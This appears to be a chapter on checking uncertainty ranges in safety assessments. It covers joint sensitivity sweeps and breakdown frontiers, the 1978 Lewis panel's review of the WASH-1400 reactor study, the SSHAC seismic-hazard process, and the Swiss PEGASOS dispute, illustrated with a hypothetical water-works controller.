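Varying only one number can miss a danger that appears only when two assumptions are both wrong. At the water works, the probability of a release is d × c, where d is the yearly probability that the dosing control fails and c is the probability that the alarm then fails. The reference model sets both to 0.001. Suppose the evidence allows d to be as high as 0.01 and c as high as 0.05.

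Raising only d to 0.01 gives a probability of 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the limit. Raising only c to 0.05 gives 1 in 20,000, half the limit. The controller passes both tests. But if both figures are at their upper ends, the probability is 1 in 2,000, five times the limit, and the controller should not run.

The combinations that just reach the limit lie on the curve d × c = 0.0001. If d is 0.001, c can be as high as 0.1, but if d is 0.01, c can be no higher than 0.01. Changing one figure at a time tests only two edges of the rectangle of possible values, but the failures are in the far corner, where both figures are high. Poor maintenance could raise both figures at once. If the developer thinks they can't both be high, it can leave the corner out of the credal set, but it should explain why.

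Contamination and the odds multiplier can be combined in the same way. With p0 at 1 in a million, the upper probability is roughly k × p0 + e. The controller passes when k is 80 and there is no contamination, and also when e is 0.00008 and the odds are unchanged. It fails when k is 80 and e is 0.00008 together, because the upper probability is then about 1 in 6,250.

Twenty uncertain figures, each set to its lowest or highest value, give more than a million combinations. If raising any of the figures always makes harm more likely, the analyst can find the worst case by setting them all to their highest values. Otherwise the analyst has to search for it. *A Bayesian computer model analysis of Robust Bayesian analyses* (2017) treats the whole statistical analysis as a computer model and explores how its answers change as two inputs vary together. Reporting only the range of answers would not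 show which combination of inputs produced the worst one.

Rosenbaum's gamma also hides a pair of choices. *Protocols for Observational Studies* splits it into the factor by which a hidden cause raises the odds of smoking, A, and the factor by which it raises the odds of dying from lung cancer, B:

gamma = (A × B + 1) / (A + B)

A gamma of 5 corresponds to a hidden cause that multiplies the odds of both smoking and dying by 9.9, or the odds of smoking by 6 and the odds of dying by 29. If the hidden cause multiplied the odds of smoking by only 5, no finite effect on lung cancer would produce a gamma of 5.

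In *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers*, Masten and Poirier (2017) call this kind of boundary a breakdown frontier. They start from a conclusion and look for the weakest combinations of assumptions that still support it. Their example uses a survey from northern Uganda, where a rebel group had abducted tens of thousands of young people and forced them to serve. Of the 448 young men in their sample, 288 had been abducted. Masten and Poirier wanted to know what share of men would earn more if they had not been abducted.

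The data give a single answer only under two assumptions. One is that abduction was random among men of similar age and household size. The other is that abduction doesn't change a man's earnings rank within his group, so a man who would be in the top tenth without abduction would also be there with it. Under both, an estimated 67 per cent of the men would earn more without abduction.

Masten and Poirier then tested the claim that at least half would. If abduction was exactly random, the claim holds even if the assumption about ranks fails for about a quarter of the men. But if the probability of abduction could differ by 3 percentage points depending on what a man would earn, the assumption about ranks has to hold for everyone. An analyst who relaxed only the assumption about ranks would have reported a margin that depended entirely on abduction being exactly random. A weaker claim, that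 at least 10 per cent of the men would earn more, is much more robust. It holds with a difference of 6 percentage points even if the assumption about ranks fails for up to 70 per cent of the men.

### Choosing the sweep to suit the verdict

A sceptic could say that the sweep still leaves room for discretion, because the developer can choose a flattering range, family or reference model instead of a flattering width.

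If a developer plots e only from 0 to 0.00005, the controller will pass at every width shown, so the regulator should require the plot to continue past the break-even width.

Choosing the family is harder. If the developer widens only the ranges for rainfall, water demand and electricity prices, and keeps the dosing and alarm failures independent, the curve stays flat at 1 in a million and looks like perfect robustness. Masten and Poirier's method guards against this by requiring the family to run from the baseline assumptions to no assumptions at all. The rainfall family never reaches that endpoint. Contamination reaches it when e is 1, and the odds multiplier approaches it as k grows without limit, provided that p0 isn't zero. This requirement rules out sweeps that vary only irrelevant assumptions, but it doesn't determine whether to use contamination or the odds multiplier.

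An overly optimistic reference model affects the families differently. If p0 should be 1 in 100,000 but the developer reports 1 in a million, the break-even k rises from 10 to 100, while the break-even e barely changes, from 0.00009 to 0.000099. A developer with an optimistic model will therefore prefer to report its margin in odds. A reviewer can ask for both measures and, if the developer discloses enough, repeat the sweep from a rival reference model. Checking who decided what to vary, and why, is part of a wider practice called sensitivity auditing.

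### Causes that nobody listed

Varying the failure rates of the listed components can't reveal a cause that the model leaves out, such as the stuck chlorine sensor.

The developer can reply that the sweep should vary the probability of the release itself. The margin then covers unlisted causes too, as long as they add no more than 99 in a million to the yearly risk.

This is a reasonable reply and a good argument for always including at least one sweep at the level of the final harm. But such a sweep only leaves room for unlisted causes, and provides no evidence about how much room they need. The test records of the dosing control, however long, don't show whether a sensor that nobody modelled adds 5 or 500 in a million to the risk.

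### Is the break-even width large or small?

The break-even width can be calculated from the reference model, the family and the limit, so a developer and its opponents can agree on it without agreeing on anything else. The calculation doesn't settle whether the true error is smaller. *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions* (2015) makes the same distinction in medical research. Without assumptions about a hidden cause, researchers can work out how strong it must be to explain an association, but they need assumptions to conclude that no hidden cause is that strong.

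Analysts can judge a break-even width by comparing it with the effects of measured variables. The guidelines on E-values recommend naming possible hidden causes and comparing the E-value with the associations of measured ones. Masten and Poirier left out each of their two measured variables in turn. Leaving out age moved the estimated probabilities of abduction by up to 6.25 percentage points, and leaving out household size moved them by up to 4.03. Their conclusion that avoiding abduction raised average wages held for shifts of up to an estimated 4.1 points, about the same as the effect of household size but less than that of age. After allowing for sampling error, they judged that the conclusion was not robust.

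An engineer could do the same at the water works. Suppose that worn pumps cause nearly all failures of the dosing control, and that a model without pump wear would put d at 1 in 50,000 instead of 1 in 1,000. Leaving out pump wear would then understate the odds of a release fiftyfold, which is uncomfortably close to the break-even k of 100. But an unknown mechanism that added the same absolute risk as pump wear would only double the present figure. Masten and Poirier warn that a conclusion can be robust by one measure and fragile by another, as the verdict is here.

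Such comparisons also include only the mechanisms that engineers know about, and the ones they missed may have larger effects. A regulator who wants a figure that doesn't depend on the developer's own list of mechanisms would have to look at how wrong earlier models of similar plants were.

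## What did the review of the first large reactor risk study find?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the *Reactor Safety Study* in 1975. The study, which engineers usually call WASH-1400 after its report number, estimated how often reactors would have serious accidents and put an error band around the answer. The NRC then paid a panel of experts to check the band, and three years after the study came out, the panel concluded that it was too narrow. Unlike the bank studies, which were mainly about understated risk, this case is about understated uncertainty in a risk estimate.

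The team described its uncertainty about each accident rate by a distribution, and the error band ran from the 5th percentile to the 95th. The band was therefore not a credal set, but a cautious reader would use the top of it much as the regulator at the water works uses the upper probability of harm.

### How the team reached 1 in 20,000

In 1957, a government laboratory estimated that a worst-case reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then promoted and regulated nuclear power, polled experts and put the probability at around 1 in a million per reactor per year. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the AEC also admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact probability.

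The AEC set up the new study in 1972 to help it advise Congress on the law covering compensation for nuclear accidents. Thomas Wellock, the NRC's historian, adds in the agency's *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history with the same title as the original, that AEC officials wanted to convince the public that accidents were very unlikely. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the work, and Saul Levine of the AEC ran it from day to day. It took 60 people three years and cost about $4 million. The NRC took over the AEC's regulatory work in January 1975 and published the final version that October.

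No American commercial reactor had yet had a core melt, in which the fuel overheats and melts, so the team had to work out the rate from the failures of individual parts. The team's method, now called probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), combines two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches each time a safety system either works or fails. A fault tree starts with the failure of one system, such as the emergency cooling, and traces it back to the broken pumps, stuck valves and human errors that could cause it. As an invented example, if a pipe burst once in 1,000 years and the emergency cooling then failed one time in 100, that path would lead to a core melt once in 100,000 years. The team screened thousands of paths and combined the probabilities of those that ended in a core melt.

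The team estimated the total probability of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, or 1 in 200 per year for the 100 reactors it expected by about 1980. It gave its probabilities an uncertainty of a factor of 5 in either direction, so the range for a core melt was 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000 per reactor per year.

In the executive summary, the team gave the 1 in 20,000 without a range and put the factor of 5 in notes under the graphs. The text mostly compared reactor accidents with other dangers. The team estimated that other kinds of accident and disaster were about 10,000 times more likely to kill large numbers of people, and that an American's chance of dying in a reactor accident was 1 in 5 billion a year, against 1 in 4,000 for a road accident. These figures counted only deaths soon after an accident and left out later cancers. The team said it was not judging whether the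 risk was acceptable.

### A panel of defenders and critics

Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee on interior affairs, thought the summary gave a misleading impression of certainty. In March 1977 he asked the NRC to have a new one written. The NRC declined, but it agreed to an independent review, and in July it appointed seven people under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Their charter was to clarify what the study had and hadn't achieved, to assess outside experts' comments on it and the team's replies, and to advise on whether and how the NRC should use such methods.

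The NRC deliberately made the panel a mix of past critics of the study, past defenders and people who had taken no position. One member worked for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the electricity industry's research body, and another for the Environmental Protection Agency. The panel was less independent than it could have been. Levine, who had run the study, recruited Lewis, and the two redrafted the charter and drew up the list of members. Another member, Robert Budnitz, took a senior job at the NRC a month before the panel reported. But Lewis told the NRC that its commissioners had never tried to influence the panel, and the findings give no reason to doubt him.

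In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) concluded that they could not tell whether the estimated core-melt probability was too high or too low. They were "certain that the error bands are understated", which meant that the factor of 5 was too small, but they could not say by how much.

### Why the band was too narrow

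The panel found errors in both directions, so it couldn't tell whether the probability was too high or too low. A fire in March 1975 at Browns Ferry, a nuclear plant in Alabama, illustrates both kinds of error. The fire disabled several safety systems that were supposed to be independent, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The panel thought that the study had treated such failures inadequately, and a reader of the study would not have identified fire as an important cause of accidents. But the staff at Browns Ferry saved the reactor by improvising, and the study had given operators little credit for being able to improvise.

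The mistakes about uncertainty mostly made the band too narrow. Some of the team's distributions rested on only a few data points. The team had examined two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 others without adding any uncertainty for the differences between them. Many of those 98 lacked an automatic pump trip that cut the calculated probability of a core melt tenfold in one type of accident. The team also failed to carry some uncertainties through to the final result.

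In the worst example, the team estimated the probability that three neighbouring control rods, which shut a reactor down, would all fail. It had evidence that a single rod fails about 1 time in 10,000. If rods fail independently, all three fail 1 time in a trillion. If one failure in every hundred causes the other two to fail, all three fail 1 time in a million. The team replaced these two figures, which differ by a factor of a million, with their geometric mean (the square root of their product), 1 in a billion. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this "boggles the mind". The ordinary average would have been about 1 in 2 million, 500 times higher.

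The same calculation would get the water-works controller approved. The geometric mean of 1 in a million (if failures are independent) and 1 in 1,000 (if they always coincide) is about 1 in 32,000, roughly a third of the harm limit. The 1 in 1,000 figure is ten times the limit.

NRC staff later estimated the reliability of shutdown systems from experience instead. In 659 reactor-years, they knew of one shutdown system, at a German reactor, that had failed when its operators tested it. From this, the panel calculated that a system would fail about 6 of every 100,000 times it was needed, four to five times the study's estimate.

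The team had also used probability where it didn't belong. Four relief valves at Browns Ferry stopped working five and a half hours into the fire, and the team calculated a 63 per cent chance that they would have failed sooner. Its formula treated the failure as random, but the valves had run out of compressed air. The panel pointed out that, by the same reasoning, a car that went 250 miles on its last tank of petrol would have a 15 per cent chance of going 500 on the next.

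Lewis and colleagues didn't accept every complaint. Critics had objected that the study team fitted nearly all its data to one type of curve, the log-normal, but the panel thought this would cause an error of at most a factor of two or three. It also defended the use of expert opinion, arguing that racetrack odds are opinions too and are remarkably accurate.

The panel could say how wide the range should have been for one part of the study, the estimate of cancer deaths. The team had allowed for up to three times as many deaths as it estimated. The panel thought a factor of about 5, and certainly no more than 10, would cover most of the disagreement among biologists about cancer at low dose rates. It blamed the team's narrow range on the choice of experts, who had not represented the full spectrum of scholarly opinion. The panel could see how far apart biologists were because they had been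 arguing about radiation and cancer for years, but no comparable debate existed about how often three control rods fail together.

### Certain about the width but not the answer

The panel couldn't have used operating experience to check whether the band was right. The largest commercial reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years without a core melt. With 95 per cent confidence, that record rules out only melt rates above about 1 in 100 a year, which is 40 times the top of the band.

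The panel instead examined how the team had constructed the band and found sources of uncertainty that the team had left out. Suppose that a factor of 5 correctly covers every source except one, which is independent of the others and also has an uncertainty factor of 5. If the errors are log-normal, the combined factor is about 10. If nobody can quantify the missing source, the combined factor is unknown but still more than 5. A reviewer can therefore show that a range is too narrow without knowing the right value or width.

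This argument can fail if the team overstated uncertainty elsewhere, or if the missing errors tend to cancel the others. The panel found one step that added spurious uncertainty. The team had "smoothed" its results by adding a tenth of the probabilities of neighboring sizes of radioactive release to the probability of each size. But the panel judged the effect small, and it seems unlikely to have made up for the omissions.

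The panel's other finding was that it could not tell whether the probability was too high or too low. This does little to discredit the estimate, because nobody should be able to tell which way a good central estimate is wrong. Widening the band can matter even to someone who wants only one number, because the mean of a log-normal distribution is higher than the median, and the gap grows with the width. The mean is about 1.6 times the median with a factor of 5, and about 5 times with a factor of 20. The average accident rate can therefore rise even if the median stays the same.

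A finding of this kind may not be enough for a safety verdict. If a reviewer at the water works shows only that the developer's e is too small, the developer's proof that the controller is safe enough fails, but the right e might still be below the break-even width. A regulator would have to decide in advance who bears the burden of proof then.

### A foot of paper

The panel had trouble following the study. The report was nearly a foot thick and had no index. About thirty pages on common-cause failures appeared word for word in two places, and an appendix sent readers to both without saying that the text was the same. Lewis and colleagues also found it hard to locate the details of calculations. They called the difficulty of following the study a major failing because other experts could trust the results only if they could trace and check the calculations.

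Experts who did manage to check part of the study often got a poor answer from the team. Some had warned that an accident could contaminate groundwater. The team replied that the concentration of radioactive strontium-90 in a small river would stay well below the legal maximum. The panel repeated the calculation with the study's own numbers and got ten times the maximum. To show that fault trees work, the team had published 50 comparisons in which the predicted failure rate was within a factor of 4 of the real one. It didn't mention that the comparisons were for simple devices such as meters and switches, where the failure rate of a single known part determines the result. One company told the panel that 34 of the 45 deficiencies it had found in the draft remained in the final version.

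The panel had some sympathy for the staff, who had received many worthless comments along with the good ones. It also rejected an accusation of dishonesty from the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group. A member of the team had written in memos that it could cover quality control at nuclear plants either by looking only for evidence that quality control was adequate or by starting from the defects that inspectors had found. He recommended the second approach, and the team eventually left his section out of its report. The panel found no dishonesty in this, but it strongly disapproved of the team for even considering the first approach. One panel member, Frank von Hippel of Princeton University, dissociated himself from this part of the panel's report.

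### The case for the study

Lewis and colleagues still thought the study was conscientious and honest, and a great advance on earlier work. They called the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more, especially to identify which accidents matter most. The study had traced much of the core-melt risk in one type of reactor to a problem with a check valve, which had since been dealt with at the reactors concerned. Von Hippel was more doubtful, and questioned whether the method could show with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than experience alone could establish.

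The industry thought that the panel had been too agnostic about the probabilities. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety* compared the panel's findings with two earlier EPRI reviews. The firm argued that the original study had most likely overestimated the risk by a factor of 12 and could not have underestimated it by as much as a factor of 4. The firm was not neutral, since it had helped to analyse the data and calculate the fault trees for that study.

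Yet Science Applications, Inc. agreed with the panel that the error bars were too small, and put the shortfall at a factor of 13. If its other figures were right, most of the missing width was at the low-risk end, and the upper bound was roughly correct. The study would then have badly understated its uncertainty without misleading a regulator who looked only at the worst case. The panel's findings don't support that reassuring conclusion, because several of the omissions it found, such as fires and earthquakes, could only add to the risk.

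### The Commission withdraws its endorsement

The NRC's chairman sent Congress the agency's response on 18 January 1979 (Hendrie, 1979). The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and accepted that the study's peer review had been inadequate. It no longer regarded the study's estimate of the overall risk from reactor accidents as reliable, but it did not replace the factor of 5 with a larger one.

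The NRC told its staff to send out the study only with the panel's report, and not to use the study's probabilities as the main basis for any regulatory decision. Staff who compared nuclear risks with other risks had to state how uncertain the figures were and mention von Hippel's point about estimates far below what experience could confirm. Staff could still use PRA to compare designs or rank accidents, as long as they took the panel's criticisms into account, and the NRC said it supported wider use of the method in regulation.

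The staff seem to have paid more attention to the criticism than to the encouragement. Tom Murley, who later ran the NRC's reactor regulation office, recalled that the decision "had a chilling effect". The NRC's historian writes that PRA was dead for only two months. In March 1979, a small loss of coolant and mistakes by the operators led to the destruction of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Rasmussen's team had identified both as important contributors to the risk of a core melt. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect this.

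The commissions that investigated the accident called for more use of risk assessment. By 1982, the NRC's new chairman, Nunzio Palladino, was calling PRA important for licensing reviews, safety requirements, new reactor designs and decisions about what to inspect.

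## How do nuclear regulators check uncertainty ranges now?

The Lewis panel examined the reactor risk study only after it was finished. In studies of earthquake hazard, reviewers now follow the work from the first plan to the final report. The practice goes back to two large studies from the 1980s that relied on experts to estimate the hazard at nuclear sites in the central and eastern United States. Their results differed significantly, so the NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI sponsored the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to recommend how such studies should use experts. The committee reported in 1997, and engineers still call its method the SSHAC process. The current instructions are in the NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018). Every American nuclear power plant now has an earthquake study that followed the process at the third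 of its four levels.

### Who builds the range

An earthquake hazard study estimates how often the shaking at a site will exceed any given strength. It combines a source model, which covers where earthquakes start, how often they happen and how large they can be, with a ground-motion model, which covers how much shaking reaches the plant. Where the evidence allows several answers, the analysts draw a logic tree with a branch for each answer. For example, the tree might have one branch for a maximum magnitude of 6.5 and another for 7. Each branch has a weight that expresses how strongly the analysts believe it, and each path through the tree gives its own estimate of the hazard. The analysts can use the weights to calculate a mean and a range, usually from the 5th percentile to the 95th. Without the weights, the estimates would amount to a credal set.

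The NRC wants everyone in a study to have a defined role. The sponsor, often the plant's owner, pays for the study and specifies what it must deliver, but stays out of the technical work. A technical integration team builds the model. Resource experts present data to the team impartially, including the data's limitations. Proponent experts argue for a particular model and defend it against questions, but have no say in its weight. A team member may temporarily act as a proponent if everyone present knows about the switch. Some who did so eventually recommended that the team reject their own models.

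The work has two phases, evaluation and integration. During evaluation, the team gathers all the data, models and methods that might matter. It holds one workshop on the main issues and the available data, and another where proponents of rival models debate them. During integration, the team builds its own logic tree, which may include new, unpublished models. At a third workshop, the reviewers question the team about a preliminary version of the tree, with calculations that show which branches contribute most to the uncertainty. The team then finalizes the tree and writes down its reasons for every weight and for every model it left out.

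The NRC suggests showing experts early results only in relative form, with each figure divided by a reference value, so that they are not tempted to choose a width that gives the verdict they want. Experts who know how much shaking a plant can withstand may otherwise adjust their model, perhaps without noticing, until the hazard comes out below that level. With relative results, they can see that one assumption raises the shaking by 30 per cent, but not whether the plant would still meet its design standard. This would help at the water works if the engineers were estimating the many failure rates in a detailed model, but it would not help with contamination, because e is almost the same number as the upper probability of harm, and everyone knows the harm limit.

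### The centre, the body and the range

The team has to capture what the NRC calls the "center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations". The centre is the best estimate, the body is the shape of the distribution around it, and the range is the distribution's upper and lower limits. The 1997 committee referred to the views of the "informed technical community", but many people took this to mean the team should poll its colleagues. The newer wording makes the team responsible for deciding which interpretations are defensible.

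A range can fail this standard by being too wide or too narrow. The team must not give a small weight to a model it considers indefensible just to look inclusive. But the NRC warns that ranges tend to be too narrow, because people underestimate their own ignorance and published models may not cover all the possibilities. Team leaders are supposed to warn the experts about overconfidence and press them on the limits of their estimates.

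The NRC acknowledges that "no quantitative test" can prove that a team has captured the right range, so confidence has to come from how the team did its work and from the reviewers' endorsement.

A sponsor can choose between four levels of study:

| Level | Who builds the model | Contact with outside experts | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About two people | Little or none | At least two |
| 2 | A small team | Individual conversations | Two or more |
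| 3 | Teams of five or more | Workshops | Ideally five |
| 4 | Several experts or small teams, each with its own logic tree | Workshops | Four to seven |

At level 4, a facilitator combines the separate logic trees, often with equal weights, and has to justify the weights. Every level has the same aim, but the NRC expects the higher levels to be more likely to achieve it, and treats levels 3 and 4 as equally reliable. It bases this on its experience of running such studies, because large earthquakes are too rare to test whether level 3 produces better ranges than level 1. The NRC's view seems plausible, since more people and more argument should reveal more omissions.

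### The closure letter

Every study needs a peer review panel. Its members comment on the plan, attend the workshops, send someone to the team's working meetings, submit written comments after each workshop and review the draft report. The team should answer each comment on the draft in writing. The review is complete only when the panel has written a closure letter stating whether the team followed the process, whether the model captures the centre, body and range, and whether the documentation is adequate.

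The SSHAC process therefore makes specific people responsible for the width of the range. Technical team members must accept the final model as their own and defend it. Panel members serve as individuals, not as representatives of their employers, and put their judgement in a letter that a regulator can read. If the water works followed this process, the developer could not submit e = 0.00005 unless specific people took responsibility for choosing it.

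The panel can point out missing data or models and object that the team has not justified a weight, but it isn't supposed to substitute its own weights. The NRC tells panel members to ask whether the team has justified its model, not whether they agree with it. This keeps the responsibility clear, but a team that argues well may get a range past reviewers who privately think it too narrow. Reviewers who follow a study for years may also come to see it as partly theirs, and the project manager, who arranges their contracts, works for the sponsor.

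The closure letter doesn't bind the regulator, which can accept the study, accept it with exceptions or reject it. The NRC considers it highly unlikely that a regulator would reject a study that properly followed the process.

### When to reopen a study

A range that was defensible in 2010 may no longer be defensible after a new fault is discovered. The Department of Energy requires a check at least every ten years for its nuclear facilities. The NRC recommends checking an old study by carrying out a new one at level 1 with current information and comparing the two. The analysts ask whether the data or methods have changed, whether those changes affect the model, whether the mean hazard has moved, and whether the technical arguments still hold. They also compare the new mean with the plant's design and, where possible, with risk targets.

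They may then keep the old study, revise part of it or replace it. Replacing it takes a new study at level 3 or 4, while a small revision may need only level 2. There is no fixed rule for how large a change must be to count.

The numerical comparisons use the mean, so they could miss a range that has become too narrow. For example, new evidence might make both very high and very low hazards more credible without changing the mean. The analysts would notice only if they took the other questions seriously, especially whether the model still represents the full range of defensible interpretations. An auditor of credal sets should also compare the old and new upper probabilities.

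### The Swiss dispute

Switzerland had a long argument over a range that the process produced. In 1999, the nuclear safety inspectorate, then called HSK and now ENSI, told plant operators to update their earthquake studies and evaluate the uncertainties comprehensively. Their association, swissnuclear, paid for a level 4 study of the four plant sites, called PEGASOS, which finished in 2004. The inspectorate had followed the study throughout and concluded that it met the requirements and set a new standard. But the inspectorate also thought the range was somewhat too wide, mainly because separate groups of experts had estimated the shaking in rock and in the soil above it. According to ENSI's *Verfügung* (2016), a later order to one of the plants, the inspectorate believed further research could narrow the range.

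Jens-Uwe Klügel, who worked at the Gösgen nuclear plant, went much further. In *Problems in the application of the SSHAC probability method* (2005), he argued that the method can greatly overestimate the hazard where earthquakes are rare, because it does not limit how much uncertainty accumulates. He reported that the preliminary results had failed all of the operators' benchmark tests. Klügel and colleagues (2006) added that methods based on expert opinion cannot correctly model dependencies among large numbers of uncertain quantities.

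Ten specialists replied in *Evaluating hazard results for Switzerland and how not to do it* (Musson, Toro and colleagues, 2005) that the supposed tests didn't validate anything. They said the tests were separate hazard calculations, often with questionable assumptions, and it meant little that their results differed from those of PEGASOS. This seems a strong reply to the tests, but it doesn't answer the objection about dependence. If the rock experts and the soil experts both allow for the same uncertainty, the final range will count it twice. The inspectorate had found a problem of this general kind. Klügel's employer had an interest in a lower hazard estimate, but that doesn't make the objection wrong. HSK (2007) still considered the PEGASOS results the best available basis for earthquake assumptions at the Swiss plants.

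In 2008, the operators began a second study, the PEGASOS Refinement Project, to reduce the uncertainty. The project drilled boreholes at the plants and developed new ground-motion models. Its managers planned to do little new work on earthquake sources beyond switching to a new national catalogue of past earthquakes, because they expected this to make little difference. The inspectorate accepted the plan but warned that the project would have to check that expectation.

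Contrary to expectation, the changes to the source model lowered the hazard significantly, according to ENSI's final review (2015). At the Beznau plant, the strength of shaking expected once in 10,000 years fell by 12 to 42 per cent, depending on which of the four teams of source experts supplied the model. The inspectorate had repeatedly asked for these experts to be consulted more fully, but the managers replied that the project was a refinement, not a complete reassessment.

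ENSI found serious weaknesses in the source model. For the area around the Leibstadt plant, two teams put more than 90 per cent of their weight on maximum magnitudes below 6.1, while a third team's distribution began at 6 and the fourth's peaked at 7. ENSI didn't expect the teams to agree, but each was supposed to represent the views of the wider community, so ENSI took the lack of overlap as a sign that they hadn't talked to each other enough. It also thought the new rates for large earthquakes were too low. For the area around Basel, where an earthquake of about magnitude 6.6 struck in 1356, the teams expected one of magnitude 6.5 every 15,000 years on average. Trenches dug across a nearby fault had revealed five in roughly the last 12,000 years.

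The inspectorate also complained that the logic trees left out important uncertainties. The new catalogue converted older magnitude measurements to a modern scale, which lowered the larger ones by 0.1. Few data supported this shift, but the logic trees had no branch for a different conversion. The experts first saw the overall earthquake rates their choices implied at a meeting in 2013, two years after they had finished, and had no chance to revise anything.

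The complaints of a wide spread and a missing uncertainty are compatible, because the four teams' estimates of the earthquake rates had both spread out by about a factor of two compared with PEGASOS and moved downwards. Near Gösgen, their estimates of the time between earthquakes of magnitude 6.5 went from between 2,500 and 7,000 years to between 4,500 and 25,000. A range can therefore become wider and still cover fewer of the dangerous possibilities. An auditor who measured only its width would have thought the new source model more cautious.

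The project's leaders rejected the criticism. In *Position on the ENSI late stage review observations of the PRP*, Abrahamson and Coppersmith (2015) wrote that the experts had known about the conversion problem since 2009 and had spent more than two years on it. They argued that a new catalogue replaces an old one, so the old one doesn't belong on the logic tree as an alternative. They also said the teams had allowed for the uncertainty in each earthquake's magnitude. They thought ENSI had overstepped a review panel's role by proposing technical solutions, and had relied on an outdated idea from 1997, the community view, instead of the NRC's later guidance. ENSI had considered that guidance, but Swiss rules referred to the original guidance.

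Both sides had a point. Under the NRC's rules, choosing which catalogues to include is the experts' job, not the review panel's. But ENSI was both reviewer and regulator, and a regulator doesn't have to approve a model just because the experts followed the rules. Abrahamson and Coppersmith also pointed out that their results were close to those of an independent model from the Swiss Seismological Service. This agreement is reassuring about the final figure, but two models can agree because their differences cancel out.

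That seems to have happened here. ENSI accepted the project's ground-motion and soil models but rejected its source model, and therefore its hazard results. It then replaced the source model with the Seismological Service's. *PEGASOS*, ENSI's summary of the affair, reports that the combination gave a higher hazard than either the project's model or the Service's. Presumably each of those models had paired a more severe part with a milder one. In May 2016, ENSI ordered the plants to use the combined results and to redo their safety analyses in stages by September 2020.

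The operators had set out to reduce the uncertainty. ENSI agreed that they had probably succeeded but could not say by how much while the source model was in doubt. The refinement's mean hazard was generally lower than that of PEGASOS, although the medians were in some cases similar. A narrower range would be expected to have this effect, which is why operators care about width.

Seventeen years passed between the first order and the last. The campaigning website energisch.ch (2013) complained that the operators' association was in charge of the study and that the plants were still not using up-to-date earthquake assumptions. The inspectorate could answer the first complaint: HSK had found the PEGASOS experts to be leading specialists from independent organisations, and the inspectorate itself had the final say. The complaint about delay is harder to answer. Somebody has to decide which figures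 apply while experts argue over a range.

### Assumptions and omissions in other risk studies

A full PRA covers burst pipes, power cuts, fires and human error as well as earthquakes. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), written for the NRC, explains how to deal with what the analysts who produce a PRA don't know, which it divides into three types.

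Parameter uncertainty is uncertainty about a number, such as how often a pump fails. Analysts describe it with a distribution and carry it through the calculation. They can underestimate the risk if the same unknown number appears more than once and they treat each appearance as a separate unknown. Suppose a plant has two identical pumps and gets into trouble only if both fail. The pumps share a failure rate, which the analysts consider equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 19 in 1,000, so the average is 1 in 100. Multiplying the averages gives a 1 in 10,000 chance that both fail. But because the pumps share a rate, the correct average is half of 0.001² plus half of 0.019², or about 1 in 5,500. Treating the two rates as unrelated would understate the risk by almost half, even if the pumps fail independently at whatever rate they have.

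Model uncertainty arises when experts disagree about how something works, such as how a pump's seals behave when they lose their cooling. A PRA contains hundreds of modelling assumptions. To find the important ones, analysts list the sources of model uncertainty, pick out those relevant to the decision, and test whether a reasonable alternative assumption could change it. Sources that could change the decision are called "key", and the plant's owner has to address them in its application. The test is close to a sweep over a small credal set with one member for each reasonable assumption.

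Analysts don't have to consider alternatives if they use a consensus model, which is a model that has a published basis, has passed peer review, is widely used and has been accepted by the NRC for the purpose. This avoids a lot of pointless work, but it also sets the width on that question to zero, even though a whole industry can be wrong. Exempting consensus models would be premature for AI systems, because hardly any world model has been used by enough people for long enough.

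Completeness uncertainty concerns what the model leaves out. Analysts can often show that a known omission is too small to matter by using a bounding analysis, which replaces a detailed model with deliberately pessimistic figures. Suppose the water works' model leaves out stuck chlorine sensors. If a sensor sticks in at most 1 year in 100, and the staff's daily water samples would fail to reveal it in time at most 1 time in 1,000, this adds at most 1 in 100,000 to the yearly risk. That is a tenth of the harm limit, and the developer can add it to the upper probability without modelling the sensor. If the bound were too high, the developer could model the sensor in detail or ask for a more limited licence. No calculation can bound the risk from causes that nobody has thought of, so regulators rely on safety margins, backup systems and continued monitoring for these.

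### Comparing the mean with the limit

Under Regulatory Guide 1.174, which covers changes that an owner wants to make to a licensed plant, the NRC compares mean estimates of risk with its guidelines. This differs from the comparison in the guaranteed-safe proposal. If a change raises the yearly frequency of core damage by less than 1 in a million, the NRC regards the increase as very small. It will consider an increase of up to 1 in 100,000 if the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000. The NRC doesn't treat these guidelines as sharp lines, and it examines the uncertainties more closely when a result is near one, but no rule requires the top of the uncertainty range to be below the guideline.

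Applying a limit of 1 in 10,000 to the mean instead of the 95th percentile makes a large difference. The 1975 reactor study's core-melt estimate has a median of 1 in 20,000 and an uncertainty factor of 5. If the estimate is log-normal, its mean is about 1 in 12,400, which is below the limit, but its 95th percentile is two and a half times the limit. With the median fixed, the mean stays below the limit until the uncertainty factor reaches about 7, while a rule based on the 95th percentile would allow a factor of only 2.

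A mean also requires weights, which a credal set doesn't have. When the three engineers at the water works disagreed, the third one's estimate of 1 in 5,000 alone put the upper probability above the harm limit. If the controller is judged by the mean instead, and the other two engineers share the remaining weight equally, it passes unless the third gets at least about 49 per cent of the weight. The dispute is then about how much each opinion should count rather than which opinions to admit.

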